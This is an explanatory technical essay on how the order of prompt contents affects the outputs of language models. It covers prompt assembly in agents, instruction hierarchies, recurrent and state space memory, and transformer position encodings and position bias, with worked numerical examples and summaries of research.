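# Order dependence in sequence models and the reliability of instructions

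## What order means for a model, and when it should matter

A model is order dependent if rearranging the parts of its input, without adding or removing anything, changes its output. The term applies to sequence models, which are programs that take an ordered series of symbols and compute something from it, such as the next symbol or a label for the whole series. Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, are sequence models for text. They have to respond to order because much of a sentence's meaning depends on it. But they also respond to changes in order that would make no difference to a person, such as listing the same four answers to an exam question in a different order, and this affects how far people can rely on them.

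Software cuts text into tokens before a language model processes it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, defines tokens as atomic units of data, such as a word or a piece of a word. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. The prompt is the text that a person or program supplies for the model to answer or continue.

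### How a system puts its input together

In a commercial product, the user often writes only a small part of the prompt. For example, an airline might run a support agent, which is a program that calls a language model in a loop and lets it use tools. The input begins with a system prompt, in which the deployer (the company running the service) sets the model's rules. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), the agent program puts this prompt at the start of every call to the model during a session. The system prompt for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is several hundred lines long. Descriptions of the available tools usually accompany the system prompt. A search program may then add retrieved documents, such as passages from the airline's refund policy. There may also be memory notes, which Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes as notes that an agent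 writes to storage outside the input and retrieves later. The user's turns and the model's earlier replies follow. If the model requests a tool, such as a booking lookup, the program runs it, appends the result and calls the model again.

The model keeps nothing from one call to the next. Peleg Pelc, Kaminka and Goldberg (2026) explain in *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* that the program has to put whatever the model should know about earlier steps into the new input. State is what a model or its environment carries forward from earlier steps, and here much of it is text that the program must arrange in some order. Anthropic defines the context, meaning everything the model receives in one call, as a "set of tokens". Peleg Pelc and colleagues describe it as a linear sequence of pieces of information, which is closer to what the model receives because a set has no order.

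The same paper shows how much a verbal description of a system can leave unspecified. It diagrams three versions of a simple agent that alternates between written reasoning (intermediate text that the model produces before it answers) and tool calls. All three have a system prompt, a user query and a loop, so the same sentence could describe any of them. The base version lists the tools in its first message. The second selects tools that suit the query and lists them in the last message. The third drops the model's earlier reasoning from the history. Peleg Pelc and colleagues report that keeping or dropping the reasoning measurably changes performance, but that is a change of content, so it is not evidence about order.

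### The model as a function of an ordered list

An input is a list of tokens, s = (s₁, …, sₙ), and a language model is a function M that takes this list and returns a probability for each possible next token. Most current language models are transformers. Just before a transformer predicts the next token, it holds a list of numbers that is its final internal representation of the prompt. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts give different representations with probability one over the random weights from which training starts.

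The proof uses the fact that, for any two prompts, the distance between their representations is a smooth (strictly, real-analytic) function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which randomly drawn weights have no chance of landing in. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different representations. They also show that ordinary training never moves the weights into the measure-zero set. In billions of comparisons on six language models, they found no two prompts with the same representation. The guarantee no longer holds if someone gives two tokens identical codes by hand or rounds the numbers coarsely.

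The theorem implies that any reordering producing a different list of tokens changes something inside the model. That change may or may not affect the answer. For example, it might lower a probability from 0.91 to 0.90 without changing a word of the reply.

The rearrangements of practical interest move whole parts of a prompt and leave the words inside each part alone. Older practice, as *A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) notes, treated the prompt as a single fixed string; the survey itself breaks it into components such as instructions, state and the user's query. Suppose, then, that a prompt has a fixed opening a, a fixed ending b, and k movable parts x₁, …, xₖ between them. A permutation π is one particular rearrangement of those parts. The model is permutation invariant over them if

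M(a, x_π(1), …, x_π(k), b) = M(a, x₁, …, xₖ, b) for every π,

and order dependent over them if the equation fails for at least one π. Four parts have 24 permutations and ten have 3,628,800, so beyond a handful of parts an experimenter can only sample. An order effect is a change in output or accuracy that someone has measured after such a rearrangement. McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues (2024), in *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning*, state invariance in the same restricted form: the order among the chosen parts drops out, and the order of words within each part stays.

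When the parts carry labels, "the same output" should mean the same content rather than the same label, because the user cares about the content. Guan, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *The Order Effect*, told GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, about a son who builds Lego castles from the instructions and a daughter who designs Lego gardens, and asked which child was smarter. The model chose the son when the options were listed as "a) my son b) my daughter", and the daughter when they were swapped. It picked the option labelled "a" both times, so comparing only the letters would miss that its answer had reversed.

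That demonstration used one run in each order, so the difference could be due to chance, because chat services commonly pick among the probable tokens at random. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli, 2026) controls for this by also sending the identical input several times. It compares the flip rate, which is the share of items whose answer changes between runs, across different orders and at a fixed order. Only the amount by which the rate across orders exceeds the rate at a fixed order counts as evidence of order dependence.

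### Written order, order of execution and rank

Discussions of order in prompts conflate three things. Written order is the order of the text in the input. Execution order is the order in which someone should perform the steps the text describes. Rank determines which of two conflicting instructions prevails.

Instructions are often written in the order they should be carried out, as in a recipe, but not always. In "Double the number after adding 3 to it", the doubling is written first but done last. Rewriting this as "add 3 to the number, then double it" reverses the written order without changing the order of execution, so a competent reader gets the same result from both.

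Guan and colleagues blur this distinction when they explain why the subject matters. They hold that a model should respond consistently "regardless of the order of its content", and as higher-stakes examples they give the order in which a patient receives medications and the actions needed to assemble machinery. Both examples concern the order in which steps are carried out. If someone swaps two steps in an assembly manual, the model's plan should change too. Their experiments fit the principle better because they shuffle passages, answer options and sentences that are being compared.

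An agent can also vary the order of its actions when the written order of its input stays the same. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same tasks five times. The agents chose similar kinds of action on each run but took them in varying order. The input was the same each time, so its written order cannot explain the variation.

An instruction hierarchy is a declared ranking of sources, used to settle contradictions between instructions. OpenAI's published hierarchy puts fixed "root" rules first, followed by system messages, developer messages, user messages and finally guidelines, which are defaults that context alone can override. Tool results and quoted text have no authority of their own. (OpenAI reserves "system" for its own rules and messages, so a deployer's system prompt counts as a developer message.) A companion piece,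 OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, gives two examples of user requests. A request for help with making a bomb is overridden by a hard safety rule, whereas a request for a "roast", a string of jokes at the user's own expense, generally overrides a default policy against abuse. The two requests can have different outcomes even at the same place in a conversation, because the rules they conflict with differ in rank.

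Under the *Model Spec*, when instructions in two messages of the same rank conflict, the later one supersedes the earlier one. If a user asks for a formal tone and two messages later asks for a casual one, the model should use the casual tone. If those two messages were reversed, it should use the formal tone.

### Which rearrangements keep the meaning

Reordering the answer options in a multiple-choice question is the standard example of a rearrangement that preserves meaning. The capital of Australia is Canberra whether Canberra is listed first or fourth. McIlroy-Young and colleagues give an example with higher stakes, in which a model summarises medical papers for a doctor. If shuffling the papers changes the summary, the doctor has reason to doubt it.

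The order of independent formatting rules should not matter either. "Use British spelling" and "stay under 200 words" are both conditions on the finished text. Neither happens before the other, so their order on the page carries no information about what the author wants.

Order matters for instructions that do not commute. Two instructions commute if performing them in either order gives the same result. "Add 3" and "add 7" commute, but "add 3" and "double" do not. Starting from 5, adding 3 and then doubling gives 16, while doubling first gives 13. The results differ by 3 for every starting number x, since 2(x + 3) = 2x + 6. Similarly, "translate this into German, then cut it to 200 words" guarantees a German text within the limit, while "cut it to 200 words, then translate it" may yield 230 words. A user who reverses such steps is asking for a different output. A model that was permutation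 invariant over the two steps would give the same output for both requests and get at least one wrong. The order of single words can matter too, since "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" describe different events.

Deciding whether order should matter in a given case can take more care than expected. Paruchuri and colleagues wanted to shuffle the images in questions that come with several pictures, but shuffling changes the meaning of a question that mentions "the second image". In one of their two image collections, 52 of 70 items referred to image position in the question or the answer options. In the other, a medical one, 5 of 200 did. They excluded these items from their main estimates. A study that includes such items will count it as a fault when a model correctly changes its answer because shuffling changed the question.

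Some rearrangements are neither clearly harmless nor clearly meaningful. Suppose a system prompt says "always reply in English" and, forty lines later, "always reply in the customer's language", and a customer writes in Spanish. A reader could take the second rule as a correction, or as a slip left over from an old draft, with the first as the main policy. OpenAI's tie-breaker doesn't apply because it concerns later messages, and both rules are in the same message. If swapping the rules changes the language of the reply, there is an order effect, but it can't be called an error because the deployer never decided what should happen. The deployer can fix this by stating which rule takes priority. Testing is needed to find out which rule models actually follow.

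Order dependence is unwarranted when rearranging a request changes the output but not the meaning of the request. The Spanish-speaking customer's case doesn't meet this definition until someone states which instruction takes precedence.

### From order dependence to unreliability

Order dependence would be a curiosity if nothing followed from it for people who use these systems. The argument that something does follow has three premises:

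1. A reliable system treats equivalent requests equivalently.
2. Deployers often do not control the order in which their system assembles its input.
3. Models change their output in response to rearrangements that preserve meaning.

So a test that presents each question in only one order overstates how reliable the system will be in use. Paruchuri and colleagues make nearly the same argument against standard benchmarks, the fixed sets of test questions developers use to compare models.

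A score from a single order "overstates" performance only in the sense that it can exceed the share of questions the model answers correctly in every order. Suppose each of 100 questions can be presented in order A or order B. The model gets 80 right in each order, but only 70 right in both. A test in either order gives a score of 80%, while the share answered correctly regardless of order is 70%. A single-order score can never fall below that share, and it is higher whenever the model gets at least one question right in the tested order and wrong in another. Average accuracy won't necessarily drop in deployment, and in this example it stays at 80%. But a single test doesn't show that the model's success on 20 of the 100 questions depends on an arbitrary choice of order.

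Engineering practice supports treating equivalent requests equivalently. Rabanser and colleagues draw on practice in aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing, and count robustness (stable performance when conditions shift) as one of four dimensions of reliability. In one of their examples, an agent receives a database record with its fields in a different order. The record is in JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data, and the order of fields in a JSON object has no meaning.

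One objection is that people read order as a cue, and they are often right to. The encyclopedia entry *Conversational Implicature* discusses the sentence "Amanda and Beau fell in love and got married". In logic, swapping the two sides of "and" doesn't affect whether the sentence is true, but a listener assumes that the love came first because a cooperative speaker tells events in the order they happened. A model that learned from human writing has similar grounds for treating position as evidence. Search engines put the best match at the top, and an author may open a list of rules with the most important one. I would expect a good human assistant to treat position as evidence in an unexplained list too. The objection holds in some cases, such as a ranked list of documents, where reordering is not clearly harmless. It doesn't apply to JSON fields or shuffled exam options, where no sensible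 speaker would use position to convey anything.

Paruchuri and colleagues note that retrieval software, tool schedulers and the interfaces of clinical and consumer products all arrange the input without asking the end user. Developers don't fully control the order either. OpenAI states that it may insert system messages whose existence or contents a developer may not know about. When a ChatGPT conversation outgrows what the model can process, the service shortens it, giving priority to the newest and most relevant material, possibly without the user's knowledge.

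A fixed template removes this variation for some products. A company that sorts incoming emails with one unchanging prompt, and tests it in the exact layout it will use, can trust the score, at least until someone edits the prompt. An agent's layout is harder to keep constant. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) contrasts the single call, whose context may be mostly static, with the agent, whose context the software repeatedly assembles, modifies and compresses. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a typical input as 10–15% stable system prompt and 20–30% retrieved documents, which are refreshed on every pass through the loop. A template can place documents after the system prompt and even sort them alphabetically, but it can't control which documents arrive, and each new one shifts the position of everything below it. When Anthropic's coding agent runs short of space,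 it continues from a summary of the conversation plus the five files it opened most recently, so the layout depends on what the agent did beforehand.

Models may respond to harmless rearrangements, but too weakly to matter, and some results suggest this. Rabanser and colleagues found that most models scored close to the maximum on robustness to changes in their environment, including reordered fields. Paruchuri and colleagues found no reliable effect from reordering tool descriptions when the request made clear which tool to use, or from reordering the worked examples in school mathematics problems.

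The near-maximum robustness scores are weaker evidence than they look, however. The measure divides accuracy after the change by accuracy before it and caps the result at 1. In the example of the 100 questions, the ratio is 80/80, a perfect score, even though 20 answers switched between right and wrong. The test also mixed reordering with renamed fields and altered date formats, so it does not isolate the effect of order. The reassuring results also contrast with the main finding of Paruchuri and colleagues, that none of the 18 models they tested in May 2026 was invariant to order. Even the steadiest model changed its answer on about 13% of items across six orders. Part of that figure is ordinary run-to-run variation, and the size of that part depends on the model and the task.

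## Recurrent models: order enters through memory

A recurrent model reads its input one token at a time and carries forward a state, here a list of numbers that has to stand in for everything read so far. At each step it computes a new state from the old state and the next token:

h(t) = f(h(t−1), x(t)).

The first token's contribution passes through the update rule f again at every later step, while the last token passes through it only once. Early neural translation systems used recurrent networks, and researchers have since returned to them because a state of constant size means long inputs take less compute to process.

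### How the update rule weights early and late tokens

Take a state that is a single number, starting at 0, with the rule h(t) = 0.5·h(t−1) + x(t). The inputs 4, 0, 0 produce the states 4, 2 and 1. The inputs 0, 0, 4 produce 0, 0 and 4. The same three numbers end at 1 or at 4 depending on their order. If the factor is 1 instead of 0.5, both sequences end at 4, because the state is now a running total. So reading in sequence does not by itself make a model order dependent. With a factor a, the state after T inputs is

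h(T) = a^(T−1)·x(1) + … + a·x(T−1) + x(T),

and only a = 1 gives every position the same weight.

In a real network, the state and the inputs are lists of numbers, and tables of learned weights replace the factor. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) gives the standard version as h(t) = sigm(W_hx·x(t) + W_hh·h(t−1)), where W_hx and W_hh are the weight tables and sigm squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1. The network applies sigm after every addition, so the state is no longer a simple total, and order generally matters whatever the weights are.

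A fixed rule discards old information at the same rate whatever the input. Many designs therefore add gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from its input to control how much of the old state to keep and how much of the new token to add. Suppose the toy model's gate is 1 for ordinary inputs, which keeps the old state, and 0 at a marker for a new topic, which erases it. A 4 then affects the final state only if it comes after the marker. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), a design from 1997, uses gates. State space models are recurrent models whose new state is a weighted copy of the old one plus a contribution from the current token. *Mamba* (2023) added a similar input-dependent mechanism, called selection, to these models.

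Liu, Achille and colleagues (2025), in *PICASO*, work out what happens to such a state when two passages change places. Let passage P on its own leave the state p, and let it multiply whatever came before it by A_P. Define q and A_Q in the same way for passage Q. Then

P before Q gives A_Q·p + q,
Q before P gives A_P·q + p.

With p = 4, A_P = 0.5, q = 2 and A_Q = 0.9, the results are 5.6 and 5. They are equal for any two passages if both factors are 1, which means neither passage causes forgetting. According to *From Markov to Laplace* (2025), Mamba-2's decay factor lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the model can approach that case but not reach it. The algebra is exact for one layer and approximate for a full model with many layers.

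Linear attention is a third family. *Transformers are RNNs* (Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues, 2020) showed that a simplified form of attention, the operation transformers use to look up earlier tokens, can run as a recurrence. Each token supplies a key k and a value v, and a later query that resembles the key retrieves the value. The state is a table S, and the basic update is S(t) = S(t−1) + k(t)·v(t)ᵀ. The state is again a running total, so if keys and values depend only on the tokens themselves, one layer ends in the same state whatever order the tokens come in.

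However, language models stack many layers, and the second layer computes its keys and values from the first layer's outputs. Each of those outputs reflects only the tokens read so far. In the sequence "A B", the output at A reflects only A, and the output at B reflects both tokens. In "B A", the output at B reflects only B, and the output at A reflects both. The second layer therefore sums different terms for the two sequences, so its result depends on token order.

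Newer versions build order into the update itself. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, describe two additions: a forget gate, which shrinks the old table at each step, and the delta rule, which is

S(t) = (I − β·k·kᵀ)·S(t−1) + β·k·vᵀ.

I is the identity matrix, and β sets the strength of the update. With β = 1 and a key of length 1, the new value replaces the old one stored under that key. If a customer gives an address in Leeds and later one in York, both under the same key, only the York address remains. A running total would blend the two. The user wants order dependence here, much as OpenAI's rule lets a later message override an earlier one of the same rank.

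### Early evidence from translation and sorting

Sutskever and colleagues used one LSTM to read an English sentence and another to write the French translation. The first network passed each sentence to the second as 8,000 numbers, however long the sentence was. They trained on 12 million sentence pairs. Reversing the word order of every English sentence, in both training and testing, improved the translations. The BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale up to 100, rose from 25.9 to 30.6. Perplexity, which falls as a model gives the correct words more probability, dropped from 5.8 to 4.7.

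They said they had no complete explanation, but offered a partial one based on distance. If the English words a, b, c translate as α, β, γ, each word normally stands three steps before its translation. With the English reversed, the model reads c, b, a, α, β, γ, and the distances become 1, 3 and 5. The average is still 3, but the first pair is now adjacent, which may give the model an easy link to learn first. They had expected reversal to make the later French words less accurate, but the reversed models did much better on long sentences.

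*Order Matters* (Vinyals, Bengio and Kudlur, 2015) extended the point to data with no natural order. When a network had to find the convex hull of a set of points, the outline that encloses them all, sorting the points by angle beforehand raised accuracy by up to 10 percentage points. The order of the output mattered too. A network that wrote out the grammatical structure of a sentence branch by branch scored 89.5 on a standard accuracy measure, against 81.5 when it wrote level by level. But some rearrangements did little harm. A language model trained on English written backwards matched one trained on normal English, at a perplexity of 86, and reversing each group of three words raised that only to 96.

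Vinyals and colleagues argue that order should not matter in principle, because a recurrent network is flexible enough to represent the same function in either order. They attribute the effect of order to the difficulty of training. In one experiment that supports this, they generated data in which a single "head" variable determined the odds for all the others, and trained LSTMs with the head either first or last. With 20,000 examples, the LSTM learned the pattern in both orders. With smaller training sets, it usually learned more easily when the head came first.

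Both papers compare networks that were each tested on the order they were trained on. The results are good evidence that some orders are easier to learn from, but weaker evidence of whether a trained model changes its answer when someone shuffles its input, which is what matters to a deployer.

Vinyals and colleagues also built a network whose reading of the input cannot depend on order. It stores each item in a separate memory slot and repeatedly takes a weighted average of the slots, with weights based on their content and not their position. When sorting ten numbers with five rounds of averaging, it got the whole list right 57% of the time, compared with 28% for an LSTM reader with the same output stage. With fifteen numbers, neither kind of network did better than 10%. Because each item has its own slot, the memory grows with the input, whereas an ordinary recurrent state has a fixed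 size.

### Choosing what to keep before the question arrives

A fixed-size state creates a second kind of order dependence, even if the update discards no information that the state could have held. *Just read twice* (Arora, Timalsina and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a long article about Galileo and the question of when he moved to Florence. The model needs to retain only one fact from the article if it reads the question first, but every fact that someone might ask about if it reads the article first.

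They made this precise with a standard problem from computer science. A model reads a set A and then a set B, and must decide whether the two share an element. Until B arrives, any member of A could be the match, so a model that reads the input only once needs enough memory to hold all of A. If A has 768 members and B has four, reading B first needs far less memory.

A second reading removes most of this difference. When the input is A, B, A, B, the model can skip the long set A at first, store the short set B, and check A against it when A is repeated. Arora and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of readings, the memory needed grows with the size of the smaller set, whichever comes first, and that a variant of a recurrent design called Based can do the task with about that much memory. They also trained small Based models to identify the element that two sets shared. The models were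 more accurate when the shorter set came first, and the difference in accuracy tended to be larger when the state was smaller. A version that could use the whole input at once was less sensitive to the order.

They then tried repetition on trained language models, using six tasks that involve finding facts in documents. Supplying the document twice raised accuracy by an average of 11.0 percentage points across 16 models. Accuracy rose from 42.8% to 52.6% for the largest Mamba model, which has 2.8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

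This result is weaker evidence for the memory explanation than it first appears. Two of the 16 models were transformers, which keep a separate record of every token, and they improved by 8.6 and 10.0 points. Averaging the published scores gives a gain of 9.3 points for the transformers and 11.3 for the 14 recurrent models, so much of the benefit probably has little to do with a small state. The repeated prompts also opened with the question or the name of the requested item, while the ordinary prompts put it at the end. Because the experiment changed the position of the question and the number of readings together, it cannot show how much each contributed.

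Repeating the prompt doubles its length, although for long documents a recurrent model can still process the doubled prompt faster than a transformer processes the original. Repetition can also confuse a model that hasn't been trained to follow instructions. On one set of questions, it raised the share of cases in which the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba produced repetitive text instead of answering from 5.5% to 32.9%.

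Lindqvist and Orvieto measured the limit on memory in practice by giving small linear-attention models arbitrary pairs of tokens and then asking for the second member of each pair. The number of pairs recalled grew roughly in proportion to the size of the state. They predicted that one layer of the size used in a language model could hold about 3,600 pairs. After training on this task, one such layer recalled 3,442 out of 4,096 pairs from a context of about 16,000 tokens.

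Ordinary training left much of that capacity unused. In one sample of web text, only 1.7% of tokens completed a rare word pair that had already appeared in the same context, so accurate recall did little to reduce the training loss. On those tokens, DeltaNet, a linear-attention model, did worse than a comparable transformer. The gap in prediction loss was 0.12 when the pair had last appeared within 511 tokens and 0.46 when it was further back. Training on text with repeated sentences, and giving more weight to predictions that benefit from a long context, narrowed the gap without enlarging the state. So when a recurrent model forgets something it read early on, its memory may still have had room for it.

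### Position in current recurrent models

Since old material decays, one would expect these models to do best when the important text comes last, and for retrieved documents they do. *Maximally-Informative Retrieval for State Space Model Generation* (2025) tested three sizes of Mamba-2 on four sets of questions, with the most relevant documents placed either first or last among those preceding the question. Last was better in all 12 comparisons, but the margin varied widely. For the largest model on one set of questions, the documents reduced the loss on the correct answer by 0.895 when the relevant ones came last and by 0.852 when they came first. On another set, the reductions were 1.189 and 0.331.

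Worked examples in a prompt show a similar pattern. *How Can Mamba Learn In Context with Outliers and Generalize Provably?* (2025) gave small models eight labelled sentences, some containing an irrelevant phrase, and asked for the label of a ninth. Mamba was more sensitive than a linear-attention model to the position of the corrupted examples. When these were next to the question, the clean examples were further back, and the gates had already weakened their influence.

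Recurrent models can also favor early items. In *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025) gave Mamba models lists of between 8 and 128 short facts of the form "Mike likes Sara" and asked about one of them. The models best recalled facts at the beginning and end of the list, and recalled those in the middle worst. The researchers traced the better recall of the earliest facts to a small group of channels (separate parts of the state) in which very little decays. Resetting those channels at the first fact sharply reduced recall of that fact, while resetting the same number of random channels had little effect. *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models* (2025) found a state space model that remembered the earliest items best. Developers therefore can't assume that moving a passage to the end will help every recurrent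 model.

When the order of the passages carries no information, averaging over orders can improve results slightly. Liu and colleagues computed a separate state for each retrieved passage and combined the states with the swap formula above. On a text-prediction test with Mamba-2, combining the states in one order improved performance by 9.2% over using no passages, and averaging over all rotations of the list improved it by 10.1%. Joining the passages themselves, with the most relevant ones last, improved it by 11.1%. Joining them in every rotation and averaging the resulting states improved it by 12.0% but required much more computation.

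Data tables are a cleaner test because the order of their rows usually means nothing. *State-Space Models for Tabular Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) compared Mamba with Hydra, a design that reads in both directions, and found Hydra 3.6% more accurate on average. Repeating the rows in several orders made the predictions less sensitive to order.

### Hybrids of recurrence and attention

Many recent models combine recurrent layers with some ordinary attention layers, which restore access to individual tokens. *Mamba-3* (2026) reports strong results both alone and in such hybrids. According to *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025), the ratio of the two kinds of layer mainly affects recall and has comparatively little effect on general text prediction. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that the recurrent layers still influence what the model looks up, because they construct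 the query that the attention layers use.

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, separated the two memories in Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B by letting each model read a context, deleting either the attention record or the recurrent state, and then asking a question. With only the attention record, the models kept 64–98% of their usual accuracy at retrieving listed items. With only the recurrent state, they retrieved none. The result was reversed for an instruction to answer in a particular language. The models kept 70–80% of their usual compliance with only the recurrent state, and about 1% with only the attention record. With only the attention record, a model could correctly name the language it had been told to use while answering in English.

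Deleting half of a model's memory might break the model in ways that reveal little about normal operation. Afendulev and colleagues therefore also paired the attention record from one context with the recurrent state from another, so that both halves came from normal reading. In at least 99% of cases, the facts in the answer came from the first context and its language came from the second.

A deployer's rule about how to answer, placed at the top of a long system prompt, may therefore depend on the part of a hybrid's memory that later text can overwrite. The experiments did not vary how much text came between the instruction and the question, so they don't show whether such a rule weakens with distance.

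## Transformers: order enters through positions and masking

A transformer keeps a record of every token instead of a running state, and each token draws on the others directly through attention. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for translation and dropped recurrence, which made training easier to parallelize. Attention does not update a state token by token, so designers have to supply the order separately.

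### Attention as a weighted average

Each token enters a layer as a list of numbers. From this list the layer computes a query, a key and a value. It scores every pair of tokens by multiplying one token's query with the other's key, entry by entry, and adding up the results. An operation called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the token's output is the weighted average of the values:

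a(i,j) = exp(q_i·k_j/√d) / Σ_m exp(q_i·k_m/√d),
o_i = Σ_j a(i,j)·v_j.

Here d is the length of the lists. Suppose a token's scores for three tokens, after division by √d, are 2, 1 and 0. The weights are then about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the three tokens' values are the single numbers 10, 20 and 30, the output is about 14.2. The formula doesn't use the tokens' positions, so listing the three in another order, each with its own score and value, gives the same output.

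The same holds for a whole layer. Let X be a table with one row per token, and let P be a matrix that rearranges the rows. Write S for the table of scores, X·W_Q·W_Kᵀ·Xᵀ/√d, where the W's are learned weights. Then

Attn(X) = softmax(S)·X·W_V,
Attn(PX) = softmax(P·S·Pᵀ)·P·X·W_V = P·softmax(S)·Pᵀ·P·X·W_V = P·Attn(X).

P can be moved outside the softmax because softmax handles each row separately and gives an entry the same weight wherever it sits in the row. Pᵀ·P cancels because Pᵀ undoes the rearrangement made by P. The feed-forward layers between attention layers process each token separately, so they also preserve the symmetry. Permuting the input therefore only permutes the outputs, however many layers there are. The word "dog" would get the same representation in "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". Vinyals and colleagues relied on the same property for their order-free reader.

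A language model with this symmetry predicts words very poorly. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained fill-in-the-blank models, which predict missing words from the text on both sides. The models' perplexity was about 4 with information about position and 147 without it.

### Position encodings

An absolute position encoding assigns a list of numbers to each position and adds it to the list that represents the token there. "Dog" becomes dog + p₁ in first position and dog + p₃ in third, so the two sentences about the dog no longer contain the same inputs. The original transformer computed the position lists from sine and cosine waves. GPT-3 learned them during training, and a model that learns its lists has none for positions beyond the longest input it was built for.

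Rotary encoding works on the queries and keys instead. Chen, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding*, call it a core component of modern transformers. Think of two entries of a query as an arrow on a flat surface. The model turns the arrow by an angle mθ if the token is at position m, and turns the matching part of a key at position n by nθ. The product of two arrows depends only on their lengths and the angle between them, so the score becomes

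|q|·|k|·cos(φ + (m − n)θ),

where φ is the angle between the arrows before turning. The positions themselves have dropped out, leaving only the distance m − n. If θ is 10° and both arrows have length 1 and start in the same direction, tokens three places apart score cos 30°, or 0.87, and tokens six places apart score 0.5. This is true at the start of a prompt and also a thousand tokens in. A real model divides each query and key into many such pairs and turns them at different speeds.

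ALiBi ("attention with linear biases") is simpler. It subtracts a penalty proportional to the distance between the two tokens from each attention score, which favors nearby text.

With these schemes, attention scores depend on where text appears in the prompt as well as on what it says. Swapping two retrieved documents of equal length changes each document's distance from the question at the end, which changes the attention scores between the documents and the question even though the words are the same.

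### The causal mask

Most current language models also use a causal mask. It sets a(i,j) to zero whenever token j comes after token i, so each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. During training, the model can therefore predict every token of a text in one pass, using only the tokens before each one.

The causal mask also makes the output depend on token order, but without position encodings this takes at least two layers, as with linear attention. The second layer averages over token representations that already contain information from earlier tokens, so its result depends on their order. Set-Based Prompting, which McIlroy-Young and colleagues developed to hide the order of chosen passages, therefore has to change both the mask and the positions.

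Haviv and colleagues found that a language model can perform almost as well with the mask alone as with learned position encodings. Their next-token model with 1.3 billion parameters and no position encoding reached a perplexity of 13.10, compared with 13.05 for learned absolute encodings and 12.51 for ALiBi. They then trained a small network to predict each token's position from its representation inside the model. After the first layer, the predictions were no better than chance, but within four layers the representations contained information about position, and by the middle of the network the predictions were about as good as for a model with learned encodings. Shuffling the text before a token raised the average prediction loss from about 4 to about 11, which shows that the model used this information.

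Haviv and colleagues conjectured that the model estimates how many tokens come before each token. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved that this is possible. Suppose the text opens with a special marker, and an attention layer gives the marker the value 1 and every other token the value 0. If the layer weights the first t tokens equally at position t, their average value is 1/t. The feed-forward layer can convert this into a position, and later layers can compare two positions to get a distance.

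The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. The signal also weakens in long texts. Between positions 10 and 11, 1/t changes by 0.009, but between positions 1,000 and 1,001 it changes by only 0.000001. This fits another finding from Haviv and colleagues, that position predictions became less precise further into the text. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) argues that 1/t is a weaker resource than an explicit encoding. Its models without explicit encodings did poorly at looking up what had followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.

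### Why early tokens gain influence with depth

The mask makes order available to the model and also gives some positions more influence than others. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (Lee and Clark, 2026) distinguishes how a model represents order (position encodings) from how its architecture processes order (position bias).

A three-token example shows how the bias arises. Suppose there are no position encodings, and each token gives equal weight to every token it can draw on. After one layer, the first token contains only itself, the second is half first and half second, and the third draws one third from each. In the second layer, the third token again takes a third from each, but two of them are now mixtures. Its shares of the original tokens are:

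- first token: 1/3·1 + 1/3·1/2 + 1/3·1/3 = 11/18
- second token: 1/3·1/2 + 1/3·1/3 = 5/18
- third token: 1/3·1/3 = 2/18

The first token can reach the third by three routes: directly in the first layer, directly in the second layer, or through the second token. The second token has two routes, and the third has only one. Adding a third layer raises the first token's share to 85/108, or 79%, and with ten layers it reaches 99.8%.

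Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that the same thing happens when the weights are unequal and depend on content. As layers are added, the share that every token draws from the first token approaches 100%, and the share from any other token shrinks at least exponentially. The theorem covers networks made only of attention, with one attention operation per layer, a causal mask and no position encodings. It assumes that the query and key weights stay below a fixed bound in every layer and that the accumulated effect of the value weights also stays bounded.

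These assumptions matter because softmax can make an attention weight small but never zero, as Lee (2025) explains in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*. When weights and representations are bounded, every permitted attention weight stays at or above a fixed positive minimum in every layer. So in each layer, every later token takes in at least a little of the first token, while the first token can draw only on itself.

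Changing the mask can change where the influence collects or how quickly it does so. If each token can draw only on a fixed number of recent tokens, the influence still collapses onto the first token, but more slowly. If the first K tokens can all draw on one another and every later token can draw on them, the influence collects on those K tokens together.

Position encodings that favor nearby text counteract the causal mask's bias toward the beginning. For an ALiBi-style penalty of strength m, Wu and colleagues found that after t layers a token draws most heavily on text about t/(e^m − 1) positions back. With m = 0.5, that is about 18 tokens back after 12 layers and 37 after 24, so adding layers moves the peak toward the beginning even though each layer on its own favors recent text. They derived a similar trade-off for rotary encoding, with a much weaker preference for nearby text, on the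 further assumption that the model relies on the pairs of dimensions that rotate most slowly.

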